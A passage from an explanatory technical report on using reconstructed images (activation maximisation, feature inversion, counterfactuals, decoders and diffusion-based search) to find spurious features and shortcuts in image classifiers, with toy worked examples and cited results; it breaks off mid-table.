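# Debugging image classifiers with reconstructed inputs

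## What can an image recovered from a network tell us about its faults?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "banana" or "dumbbell". Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Developers usually judge them by the share of new photographs they label correctly, but that share doesn't show which parts of a photograph the network relied on. One way to find out is to compute an image that produces a chosen response inside the network or at its output, and have a person inspect it for things that shouldn't be there. This report calls any such image a reconstruction, whichever algorithm computed it.

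The best-known example is *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from random noise and gradually changed the pixels until a network classified the image as a chosen object, such as a banana. For "dumbbell", the resulting images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The researchers guessed that the training photographs had perhaps never included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The post reports no test of that guess on real photographs.

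### Layers, units and features

Networks of that period typically stacked 10 to 30 layers. A layer is a set of units, each of which computes its response from the outputs of the previous layer. In many layers a unit applies one small filter at every position in the image, so its response is a map of numbers; in the last layers it is a single number. According to Mordvintsev and colleagues, early layers usually respond to edges and corners, middle layers to parts such as a door or a leaf, and the last few to whole buildings or trees. The final layer gives one number per class, the class score (or logit), and a fixed formula converts the scores to probabilities. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, has 1,000 class scores.

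Training adjusts the network until the correct class tends to get the highest score, regardless of what in the photograph raises that score. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) therefore separate core features, which are always part of the object, from spurious features, which are likely to appear with the object but are not part of it. For example, fingers are a spurious feature in photographs of the class "band aid".

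Some spurious features reflect the world, such as the grass that cows stand on. Others, called dataset artefacts, exist only because of how somebody assembled the dataset. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) lists rulers and band-aids in photographs of skin lesions, and watermarks that scanning devices add. The distinction is not always clear. A dermatologist's pen mark on the skin has a medical meaning but does not cause the lesion to be malignant, and it takes someone who knows the field to say that a classifier should ignore it.

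A network may learn a rule that relies on a spurious feature of the data instead of core features. Such a rule is called a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their results, as rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

### Why the test set misses it

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer trains two classifiers to tell dumbbells from kettlebells. In the photo collection, 95% of the dumbbells are in somebody's hand and 95% of the kettlebells stand alone on the floor. The developer compares the classifiers on 2,000 photos set aside at random from this collection. One classifier responds only to arms, while the other responds to the shape of the weight and gets 94% right whatever the surroundings.

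| Test photographs | Number | Arm classifier: correct | Shape classifier: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumbbell, arm in view | 950 | 950 | 893 |
| Dumbbell, no arm | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Kettlebell, arm in view | 50 | 0 | 47 |
| Kettlebell, no arm | 950 | 950 | 893 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,900 (95%) | 1,880 (94%) |

The arm classifier has the best average accuracy, so a developer who chooses by that score will deploy the faulty model. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) describe this as the ordinary situation. Validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so accuracy stays high throughout model selection.

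Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where a classifier does worst. In the table it is 0% for the arm classifier and 94% for the shape classifier, which clearly distinguishes them. But the developer can compute it only after thinking to check for arms and labelling which photographs show them. Even labels would not help if the source held no dumbbells without arms and no kettlebells with them, because the two middle rows would be empty. Geirhos and colleagues built a toy version of this case by training a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once the positions changed.

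Real networks fail less completely than the arm classifier. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, so the training results didn't reveal the problem either. Measuring the 60% required a test set with many of the rare cases. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists 642 test images of waterbirds on land, as many as on water.

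### The questions that reconstructions answer

Worst-group accuracy serves someone who already suspects the arm. Reconstructions are a way of arriving at the suspicion, and there are three main kinds.

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes the response of a chosen unit or class as large as possible. People often call the resulting images, such as the dumbbells with arms, feature visualisations. The search works poorly on its own, so Mordvintsev and colleagues added an image prior, a constraint that keeps the result looking like a natural image. Their prior required neighbouring pixels to be correlated.

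Feature inversion shows what information a network keeps about a particular photograph. It records the network's activations for the photograph, then searches for another image that produces the same activations. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) did this layer by layer for an ImageNet classifier. Images recovered from the convolutional layers, which make up most of the network, stayed close to the photograph and only grew fuzzier with depth. Images recovered from the last layers showed a loose arrangement of parts, and inverting a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos of different sizes in different places. For debugging, the information lost matters as much as the information kept, because if two different objects produce the same activations at some layer, no later layer can distinguish them.

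A counterfactual image is a real photograph altered as little as possible until the classifier's prediction changes, so it shows which changes affect the answer. If the smallest edit that turns "kettlebell" into "dumbbell" adds a hand and leaves the weight unchanged, the classifier may be relying on the hand. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, used such edits to detect spurious features in ImageNet classifiers. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) argues that a crude counterfactual that correctly exposes the features the classifier uses is more useful than a polished one that doesn't.

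The more common tool for this job is the saliency map, a heat map of the parts of a given image that most affected the prediction. It works well when the image contains the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier to recognise smiles using photographs whose watermark was usually bolder when the person smiled, and the heat maps highlighted the watermark. On an image without the spurious feature, though, the map can look sensible even if the network has learned the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that confirming a suspicion with a saliency map requires images that contain the suspected feature.

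In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) extend the complaint to every method that works through a dataset. Such a method can only describe the network's behaviour on features the user already has examples of, and a user with the right images might learn as much by looking at the network's outputs. Activation maximisation avoids this limit because it can build the arm from noise, and a counterfactual can add an arm to a photograph that had none. Feature inversion does not avoid it, because somebody must still choose a revealing photograph.

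Reconstruction can also help interpret a heat map. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the heat map for a unit covered both a cougar and some wires. They altered the photograph to increase the unit's response, and the change showed that the unit responded to the wires.

### An early use: cars in the water

People were debugging with inverted features before the dumbbell images appeared, using systems whose features were designed by hand. Object detectors of the early 2010s commonly used HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of a set of directions within each cell. Only the classifier that scored these features was trained. One such detector, run on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of photographs with 20 kinds of object, detected a car with high confidence in a patch of open water.

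To see why, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, in *HOGgles*, turned the HOG description back into a picture. From about a million image patches, they learned a dictionary of small image pieces and a matching dictionary of HOG patterns. Their algorithm expresses a given description as a combination of a few HOG patterns, then adds up the matching image pieces in the same proportions. The picture it produced for the water looked like a car. Likewise, the pictures recovered from buses that the detector had confidently mistaken for chairs looked like chairs, and those from cherries it had confidently mistaken for people looked like people. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused these errors, and that more data or a better learning algorithm would probably not remove them.

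Online workers also tried to name the objects in inversions of 2,000 image windows, choosing from 20 categories, where guessing gives 5%. They got 38.3% right, compared with 19.1% when they saw the black-and-white diagram that researchers normally used for HOG. In another experiment, people replaced the trained classifier, with 25 of them judging each window. They matched the detector at recognizing cars, did slightly better with chairs and slightly worse with people. They were nearly perfect when they saw the original photographs of chairs instead.

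This is good evidence that information is lost between photograph and picture, but HOG may not account for all of the loss. Mahendran and Vedaldi measured how well the inversions matched the descriptions they came from. On average, the mismatch was 66% of the typical distance between the descriptions of two different photographs; their own slower method reduced it to 28%. The dictionaries also add content of their own. They often coloured grass and sky correctly, although HOG does not explicitly encode colour. Some of the car in the water may also have come from the dictionaries. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a longer version of the work, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues limited their verdict to "these particular failures". Object recognition had since advanced by replacing HOG with richer, learned features, which fits their diagnosis.

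### From image to repair

The HOG study started with a picture, identified a cause and proposed a remedy. The same process takes a few more steps for a trained classifier. Pahde and colleagues use a cycle in which they reveal a bias, model how the network represents it, revise the network and evaluate it again. A diagnosis that starts from a reconstruction, with dumbbells as the example, goes as follows.

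1. Make the image. The developer picks a class score, a unit or a misclassified photograph and computes several reconstructions, since many different images can produce the same response.
2. Read it. Someone has to notice the arm and recognise it as an arm. Casper and colleagues warn that people often find synthetic features hard to describe.
3. Form a hypothesis specific enough to be wrong, for example that an arm raises the "dumbbell" score even with no dumbbell in view. The image alone does not establish this. A synthetic arm may owe its effect to some pattern in the pixels that no viewer would notice.
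4. Test it on real images. Dumbbells lying on the floor should get lower scores, and arms without dumbbells higher ones. Adebayo and colleagues offer a measure that fits: take images which the classifier does not assign to the class, add the suspected feature, and count how often the prediction switches to that class. They treated a rate above 85% as proof of reliance and a rate below 10% as a clean result.
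5. Repair the model. The developer can collect the missing photographs, train on edited ones, or suppress the feature inside the network, and then has to measure worst-group accuracy again, on images that include the rare groups.

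## How is an image computed from a network's activations or outputs?

Software computes a reconstruction by adjusting an image's pixels while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Training adjusts the weights instead and leaves the photographs unchanged. Both need a gradient, a list of numbers that gives how fast the result would rise or fall with a small change in each weight or pixel. Training software already computes gradients for the weights by working backwards through the layers, and it can continue the same calculation to the pixels.

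A network with two inputs can show most of what can go right and wrong in reconstruction. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, the amount of object c and the amount of background b, and the network computes the class score c + 2b. The network has learned a shortcut, since it weights background twice as heavily as the object. A developer who can't see the formula has to find this fault from reconstructions.

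### Maximising a class score

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wrote activation maximisation for an ImageNet classifier as a search for the image I with the highest value of

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

S(I) is the class score, ‖I‖² is a penalty equal to the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Pixel values are measured relative to the average training photograph, so the penalty favours images close to that average.

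1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and read off the class score.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel.
4. Subtract the gradient of the penalty.
5. Move every pixel a small step in the resulting direction.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the total stops rising.

Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image instead of noise and added the average training image back at the end. To study a unit inside the network, the developer replaces the class score S(I) with the unit's response.

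In the two-number network, the gradient of the score is always (1, 2). The penalty is (c² + b²)/2, so its gradient is (c, b). Each step of the search in the table moves by half the difference between the two gradients.

| Step | Object c | Background b | Score | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (noise) | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 3.75 | 2.34 |
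| 3 | 0.93 | 1.73 | 4.38 | 2.46 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

The search settles at (1, 2), so the reconstruction contains twice as much background as object. This is the same ratio as the hidden weights, so the developer can see the fault in the image. Without the penalty, the search would never stop, because adding more object or background always raises the score.

Simonyan and colleagues maximised a class's score rather than its probability, which the classifier computes from all the scores. A search can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others, and the images were less clear when they maximised probability. If a second class in the small network scored c − b, the probabilities would depend only on the difference between the two scores, 3b, and the search would add background and no object. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better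 images from scores in *Feature Visualization*. They mention another possible reason, which is that the formula for probabilities may make the search harder.

### Matching the activations of a photograph

Feature inversion replaces the score with a measure of mismatch. Mahendran and Vedaldi took the activations Φ₀ of a photograph at some layer and searched for the image x with the lowest value of

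‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

Φ(x) stands for the activations that x produces at the same layer. (The formula leaves out a constant that scales the pixel values.) The first term, the matching loss, is zero when the two sets of activations agree. R₁ adds up the sixth powers of the pixel values, which penalises extreme pixels heavily and ordinary ones hardly at all. R₂ is total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. The search again starts from noise, but this time it minimises the objective, and each step follows a running average of recent gradients.

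A photograph that shows only the object, (5, 0), has a score of 5. If the developer inverts that score, any image with c + 2b = 5 matches it perfectly, so the penalty determines the result. The matching image with the smallest sum of squares is (1, 2), whose sum is 5, compared with 25 for the photograph. The inversion therefore shows two units of background that the photograph does not contain.

That background reflects a real property of the network, which gives (1, 2) and (5, 0) the same output, but it is false as a description of the photograph. The amount of background also depends on the penalty. If the network stays the same but the penalty on b² is four times as large, so that the search minimises c² + 4b², the result is (2.5, 1.25), with twice as much object as background. Many inputs produce the same output, and the image prior determines which of them the search returns.

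Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 20 processing stages of a real network for 100 photographs. They measured the remaining mismatch on the same scale they used for HOG. With the settings they judged best, it was 10% at the first stage, rarely much above 20% at later stages, and 8.5% at the last stage, the class scores. So the deepest inversions match the original scores closely, even though they look like loose arrangements of parts. Inverting the class scores also recovered distinctive features of an abstract pattern that belonged to none of the classes.

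The method can also invert part of a layer. The network tested keeps two groups of units separate through its early layers. Inverting one group produced blurred colour, and inverting the other produced fine detail in light and dark. Inverting only the units at the centre of a layer sometimes produced an image that filled a much smaller area than the part of the input those units are connected to. A developer could use the same technique to find which units carry information about a suspected watermark and which part of the image it comes from.

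### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, a decoder, trained to reconstruct a photograph from the classifier's activations. They ran ImageNet photographs through the classifier, recorded the activations, and adjusted the decoder to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. Training is slow, but the trained decoder reconstructs each image in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

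A decoder trained to minimize squared error returns an average. Suppose two equally common photographs produce the same activations, and one pixel is black (0) in the first and white (1) in the second. The decoder must output the same value g for both. Its average squared error is g²/2 + (1 − g)²/2, which is lowest at g = 0.5, a grey that neither photograph has at that pixel. Over a whole image, the error is lowest for the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how common they are. This average is sharp where the activations determine the details and blurred elsewhere.

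In the two-number network, suppose that half of the training photographs with score 5 are (5, 0) and half are (1, 2). The decoder returns their average, (3, 1), for either one. The prior now comes from the photographs used to train the decoder, so a different collection would give a different average.

Deep layers keep more of the image than Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions suggested. In their images from the last layers, the original colours and positions had disappeared, but Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders roughly recovered both, even from the final scores. When they recoloured a photograph of a red apple green and blue, the decoder reproduced the colours. It relied mainly on the scores of unlikely classes, since keeping only the five highest scores gave worse reconstructions than removing those five. A feature missing from one reconstruction may therefore still be present in the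 activations.

A decoder can also add details that are not in the activations, as the dictionaries did in the HOG study. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoders produced colour images from hand-designed features computed on black-and-white versions. The colours were mostly plausible but occasionally wrong.

In the later paper *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) separated two goals that the word "inversion" covers: finding an image that the network treats like the photograph, and recovering the photograph itself. They designed a new decoder to do both, using another network trained to spot unnatural images. The table gives the errors in percent, where 100 means no closer than another photograph picked at random. The layers run from the last convolutional layer to the class scores.

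| Layer | Search, Mahendran and Vedaldi: pixels / activations | Decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015): pixels | Decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016): pixels / activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 5 | 71 / 19 | 35 | 43 / 37 |
| Fully connected 6 | 80 / 19 | 51 | 55 / 48 |
| Fully connected 7 | 82 / 16 | 56 | 61 / 45 |
| Class scores | 84 / 9 | 58 | 63 / 29 |

The search produces images that are almost as far from the photograph as a random one, yet the network responds to them in nearly the same way. A decoder's images are closer to the photograph, but the network responds to them less similarly. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the newer decoder for layer 6 on pixel differences alone, the error was 46% in pixels and 79% in activations. The average in the small network still scores 5 because its formula is a plain sum, but a real network can respond to a blurred average quite differently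 from the images that went into it. For debugging, a decoder is a good way to check whether the activations still contain a hospital's text marker. To see what the network treats as equivalent to a photograph, a developer needs a method that matches the activations.

Pixel errors also need careful interpretation. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that a plain grey image has half the error of correct zebra stripes shifted by one stripe.

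### Why a free search ends in noise

On a real network, a search without a prior produces a less readable result than (1, 2). Olah and colleagues describe the usual result as noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network responds to strongly. They don't claim to understand the cause fully, but they trace part of it to the many layers that shrink the image, either by applying their filters only at every second position or by keeping one value from each small block. When the gradient passes back through such a layer, some pixels receive more of it than their neighbours, in a regular grid. Each update then adds a faint checkerboard to the image, and these build up over many updates.

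The number of pixels matters too. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, all of which the search can adjust. If each one moves slightly in the direction that raises the score, the combined effect can be large even though the changes form no visible object. Adversarial examples work similarly: a tiny, deliberate disturbance to a photograph changes the prediction. Such patterns hardly occur in photographs, so training does little to discourage the network from responding to them. (They are less common in reconstructions from adversarially robust models.)

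Mahendran and Vedaldi showed how many of these images there are by making their smoothness penalty a hundred times weaker. The mismatch at the class scores fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the reconstructions barely resembled natural images. A close match therefore doesn't mean that a reconstruction will be useful to a person.

### What the hand-made priors do

Smoothness penalties reduce the fine patterns directly. For each pixel, total variation squares the differences from the neighbours to the right and below, adds the two squares, and raises the sum to the power β/2. It then totals the results over the image. If a row of pixels rises from 0 to 10, one jump of 10 and ten steps of 1 both add 10 to the penalty when β = 1. When β = 2, the jump adds 100 and the ten steps together add 10. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their images with β = 1. Setting β to 2 removed the spikes but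 blurred the edges. Blurring the image after each step has a similar drawback. Such smoothing could remove small printed text, such as a watermark, that a developer is looking for.

With random shifts, the program moves the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. Moving a checkerboard by one pixel puts its dark squares where the light ones were, so a pattern that helps in one step tends to hurt in the next. An object such as a dumbbell is still recognizable after the same shift. Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, size changes of up to 5% and a second shift of up to 8 pixels in each of 2,560 steps.

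With the Fourier parameterisation, the search adjusts striped wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of these waves, from broad to very fine, and each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its stripes). The program first rescales the waves so that broad ones change quickly and fine ones slowly.

Suppose that in the small network the program controls a number v, with b = v/2. One unit of v now adds only one unit to the score, the same as one unit of c. The first uphill step from a blank image therefore adds twice as much object as background, whereas before it added half as much. With the same penalty, the search still ends at (1, 2), because rescaling changes the route but not the location of the peak. But a real network has many peaks, and the route affects which one the search reaches. Olah and colleagues could not determine whether their version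 only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images.

### Fixing the magnitudes

This recipe stopped working on newer networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and relates every patch to every other. The images had far more energy in the fine waves than photographs do, which had not happened with older networks.

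Fel and colleagues' method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, which halves the number of quantities to search over. They based this on experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase. With the magnitudes fixed, the fine waves can no longer grow, and two random disturbances are enough, namely added noise and crops that cover a quarter of the image on average.

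Fel and colleagues made images for 500 ImageNet classes from each of three networks and tested them on six other classifiers. Those classifiers recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of the MACO images, depending on the pair of networks, compared with 20% to 64% for the older Fourier method. In another experiment, 174 people saw two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to choose the copy that would get the higher score for a class. People who had first seen MACO images for that class chose better than those who had seen Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than people who had seen no reconstructions.

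Recognition by other classifiers is an odd measure for debugging, though, because if one network has learned a peculiar shortcut, the other six may well fail to recognize an accurate picture of it. Fel and colleagues concede that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose waves differ from those of natural photographs, and that such an image might do worse on their measures. The full method also produces a lower class score. On one network, the score reached 5.1, compared with 11.7 without the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas.

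*Feature Accentuation* (2024) tried both parameterisations on searches that start from a real photograph and strengthen whatever a unit responds to. The MACO version fixed the magnitudes to those of the photograph. The MACO images were slightly noisier and had lower contrast than the Fourier ones, which the paper attributes to MACO constraining the search too much in this setting.

### Drawing several images for one output

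Many images can share an output, so looking at just one can be misleading. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a unit's reconstruction showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. They then computed several images at once and added a reward for making them different. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur, and the real images that activated it included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the reward can introduce unrelated details.

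A trained generator can produce such varied images without a new search each time. Dosovitskiy and Brox explained in 2016 that random input alone would not make their decoder do this, because the training data has only one photograph for each set of activations and nothing rewards the decoder for producing a different image. *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) adds such a reward. Its generator receives random numbers and a coded class label, and learns to make images that the frozen classifier assigns to that class. One term of the loss penalizes similarity between the features of the images in a batch.

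Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, modified this method to require near-certain predictions. For four standard datasets of small images, including handwritten digits and house numbers, they generated images that the classifiers assigned to each of the ten classes with almost full confidence. The images look clearly different from the training data, although Suhail and Sethi don't measure the difference. High confidence therefore doesn't mean that an input resembles the training data. The images don't show which spurious feature, if any, the classifier uses on photographs.

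*Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) samples the possible inputs more directly. It starts from the desired probabilities and inverts the network one layer at a time. At each layer it computes the smallest input that gives the required output, then adds a random vector from the layer's null space, the set of changes that don't affect the output. In the two-number network, the smallest input for a score of 5 is (1, 2), and the null space consists of multiples of (2, −1). Adding (2, −1) twice gives the photograph, (5, 0). Adding it four times gives (9, −2), which also scores 5 but can't be a photograph because its amount of background is negative.

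A single-layer digit classifier maps 784 pixels to 10 outputs, so an image can change in at least 774 independent directions without affecting the outputs. Pattichis and colleagues generated images for networks with one, two and six layers, and each image received a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. The images from the single-layer network faintly resembled digits. The others looked like random noise, even though the six-layer network classified 96.9% of validation images correctly. Their layer-by-layer method requires invertible activation functions, which excludes a very common type. For two vision transformers, they used a different search and again got noise. The experiments show how many strange inputs a network accepts, but images generated without a prior give a developer nothing to interpret.

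### Working backwards from one photograph

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (Shu, 2026) also avoids an image prior but stays close to a real photograph. The method runs the photograph through the network, picks one channel, and sends its activations back to the pixels along the path a gradient would take. The raw signals are faint and covered in grid patterns, so Shu rescales them between blocks of layers by a few learned numbers that are the same for all positions in the image.

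On ImageNet photographs, with one common network, Shu's method scored 0.42 on an index of structural similarity where 1 means identical. A decoder in the style of Dosovitskiy and Brox scored 0.16, and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search scored 0.08. On a collection of small images enlarged for the network, the decoder scored 0.60 and Shu's method 0.33. But when the same outputs were compared at the original size, Shu's method scored 0.44 and the decoder 0.28.

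The comparison is not quite fair, because the backward path depends on how the photograph activated every layer along the way, whereas a decoder receives only the deep activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised this point about an earlier backward method, which they said shows how the network arrived at an output rather than what information the output preserves. So a detailed scene in Shu's image of a deep channel is weak evidence that the channel alone contains the scene.

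The more useful result for debugging is that combining channels can suppress the background. Each class score adds some channels and subtracts others. In photographs of birds and pets, the images built from the added channels and from the subtracted channels each contained both the animal and its surroundings, but the animal dominated the combined image. In terms of the small network, suppose one channel gives (3, 2) and another gives (1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first leaves (2, 0), which cancels the background. A developer who finds grass in the image of one channel should therefore check whether it remains in the class score.

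Shu tested the images by removing channels. For the Birman, a cat breed, Shu first removed channels whose images concentrated on one cat's tail. With 70% of the channels gone, the average probability of "Birman" on test photographs was 0.61, compared with 0.83 when channels were removed in random order. Backgrounds did not cancel out in a vision transformer, so this effect may not hold beyond convolutional networks.

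### Leaving the background out

Some people use inversion to make synthetic data for compressing a model or training a new one when the original photographs are unavailable. For them, a reconstructed background is a nuisance. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that images computed from vision transformers included things that merely accompany the class, such as a gardener with a sunflower, or mountains and a lake with a bird. The paper calls this "hallucination", attributes it to spurious correlations that the model memorised in training, and presents a method that suppresses it.

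A vision transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much each patch contributes to the final summary of the image. At four points early in the search, Hu and colleagues discard the 30% of remaining patches with the lowest weights, until about 77% of the image is gone. This made the search up to 3.8 times faster. In one test, a small model trained on the trimmed images reached 90.1% accuracy, compared with 69.5% when trained on complete images. On a harder dataset, there was almost no difference.

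A debugger may want to see the parts that this method removes. In the two-number network, forcing b to stay at zero moves the best image from (1, 2) to (1, 0), which hides the shortcut. The real method is less predictable because it uses attention weights to determine what counts as background. It might keep a lake that the model relies on heavily but remove a weaker spurious feature.

The discarded patches may still be useful for training. *Patch Rebirth* (Heo and Choi, 2025) found that even randomly chosen patches can come to contain knowledge that a new model can learn from, if the search continues long enough. Its method repeatedly sets aside the informative patches as finished images and keeps working on the rest instead of deleting them. This was up to ten times faster than inverting whole images, and the models trained on the results had similar accuracy.

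## What do image generators and language models add to a reconstruction?

The priors described so far are simple rules about pixels, such as smoothness. An image generator is a much stronger prior, because it has learned what images usually look like from a large collection of photographs. The search adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, and the generator turns that input into an image. This makes reconstructions far easier to read, but the generator can add surroundings that were common in its training photographs, and it can't draw things it never learned. If a reconstruction shows an arm next to a dumbbell, the developer has to work out whether the arm comes from the classifier or the generator.

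### Searching over a generator's input

Early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN's generator turns a list of numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell those images from real photographs. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues took a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained in this way to invert a network's activations, and searched over its input. In simplified form, they looked for the input z with the highest value of

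S(G(z)) − λ‖z‖²

G(z) is the image the generator makes from z, and S and λ mean the same as in the search over pixels. The gradient passes back one stage further, from the image to z, and the generator's weights stay fixed too.

A generator can add background to a reconstruction even when the network ignores background. Suppose the generator was trained only on images with equal amounts of object and background, so that G(z) = (z, z). For the two-number network, which computes the score c + 2b from the amounts of object (c) and background (b), the search with the earlier penalty, (c² + b²)/2, maximises 3z − z² and ends at the image (1.5, 1.5). For a sound network that scores c alone, it maximises z − z² and ends at (0.5, 0.5), which contains as much background as object. A search over pixels would have distinguished the two networks, because it ends at (1, 2) for the faulty one and (1, 0)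 for the sound one.

Recent methods mostly use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually guided by a text description. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, encodes the description with part of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with captions.

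In *DiffExplainer* (2024), Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a soft prompt, made of lists of numbers in place of words, and adjusted the numbers to raise the classifier's response. The numbers need not correspond to words, so a developer can't read the prompt that produced an image.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the diffusion model improves the images. It used CLIP to score each image from 0 to 1, based on whether the image was closer to the phrase "bad photo" or "good photo" of the class. The GAN method of Nguyen and colleagues scored 0.57, a later version of Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search 0.72, and DiffExplainer 0.90. But this score only measures how good an image looks and how well it fits the class name. An image containing an arm could score just as well whether the arm came from the generator's own tendency to add one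 or from the classifier.

### One search for three tasks

*DiG-IN* (2023) also adjusts the inputs of Stable Diffusion, runs the finished image through a classifier, and sends the gradient back through the denoising steps. Developers can use it for different tasks by changing the quantity it maximises.

To find images on which two classifiers disagree, the search raises one classifier's confidence in a class and lowers the other's. This method exposed systematic errors in a classifier built from CLIP, and the same errors occurred on real photographs. The comparison is useful for debugging because both classifiers receive the same image, so any bias in the generator affects both. However, it can't reveal a shortcut that both classifiers use, and they are likely to share one if they were trained on the same photographs.

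To examine a unit, the search raises or lowers the unit's response, starting either from random noise or from inputs that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a particular photograph. The researchers used photographs to check units that Singla and Feizi had marked as spurious after selecting the five most important units for each class and having people judge them. For the class "fiddler crab", raising the response of one such unit made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand. A unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effect on dry grass. These pairs are better evidence than a single image, because a generator's tendency to put crabs on sand would not explain why the sand disappeared when the response fell. They show that the unit responds to sand, but not how much the class score depends on the unit.

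The remaining task is to make counterfactual images, where the search raises the probability of another class. Medical researchers do the same with generators trained on scans. The quality of a counterfactual is limited by how well the generator can depict the target class. Stable Diffusion causes some of the failures in *DiG-IN*, including one involving the Clumber, a breed of spaniel.

### Turning the reconstruction into words

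Carnemolla and colleagues wanted a written description. For a chosen class, their system, DEXTER, searches for ordinary words that make Stable Diffusion draw what the classifier responds to.

1. The program starts with a sentence that has one to six blanks, such as "a picture of a … with … and …".
2. It puts a soft prompt of 768 numbers in front of the sentence and passes both to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. BERT scores every word in its vocabulary for each blank, and the program picks one word per blank with a technique that still lets gradients through.
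3. A fixed table translates these words into CLIP's vocabulary. Words without a counterpart become zeros, which teaches the search to avoid them.
4. Stable Diffusion draws an image from the completed sentence.
5. The classifier gives the class a probability p, and the loss is −log p. This is 2.3 when p is 0.1 and only 0.1 when p is 0.9. The gradient of the loss passes back through all the models to the soft prompt, which is the only thing that changes.
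6. After up to 5,000 rounds, the program keeps 50 images that the classifier assigns to the class. The language model GPT-4o mini describes each in a sentence, and a second copy of it turns the descriptions into a report, which has to end by stating whether the class is biased.

The gradient weakens as it passes through so many models, so the program stores the word with the lowest average loss so far for each blank and rewards BERT for choosing it. When the sentence had several blanks, this reward raised the average number of images that the classifier assigned to the intended class from 12 to 75 out of 100.

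That test covered 30 ImageNet classes. Singla and Feizi's annotators had marked the five most important units as all spurious in 15 of them and all core in the other 15. For each class, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from the final words and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class. They did the same with three other kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | Classes with spurious features | Classes with core features |
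|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2 | 47.7 |
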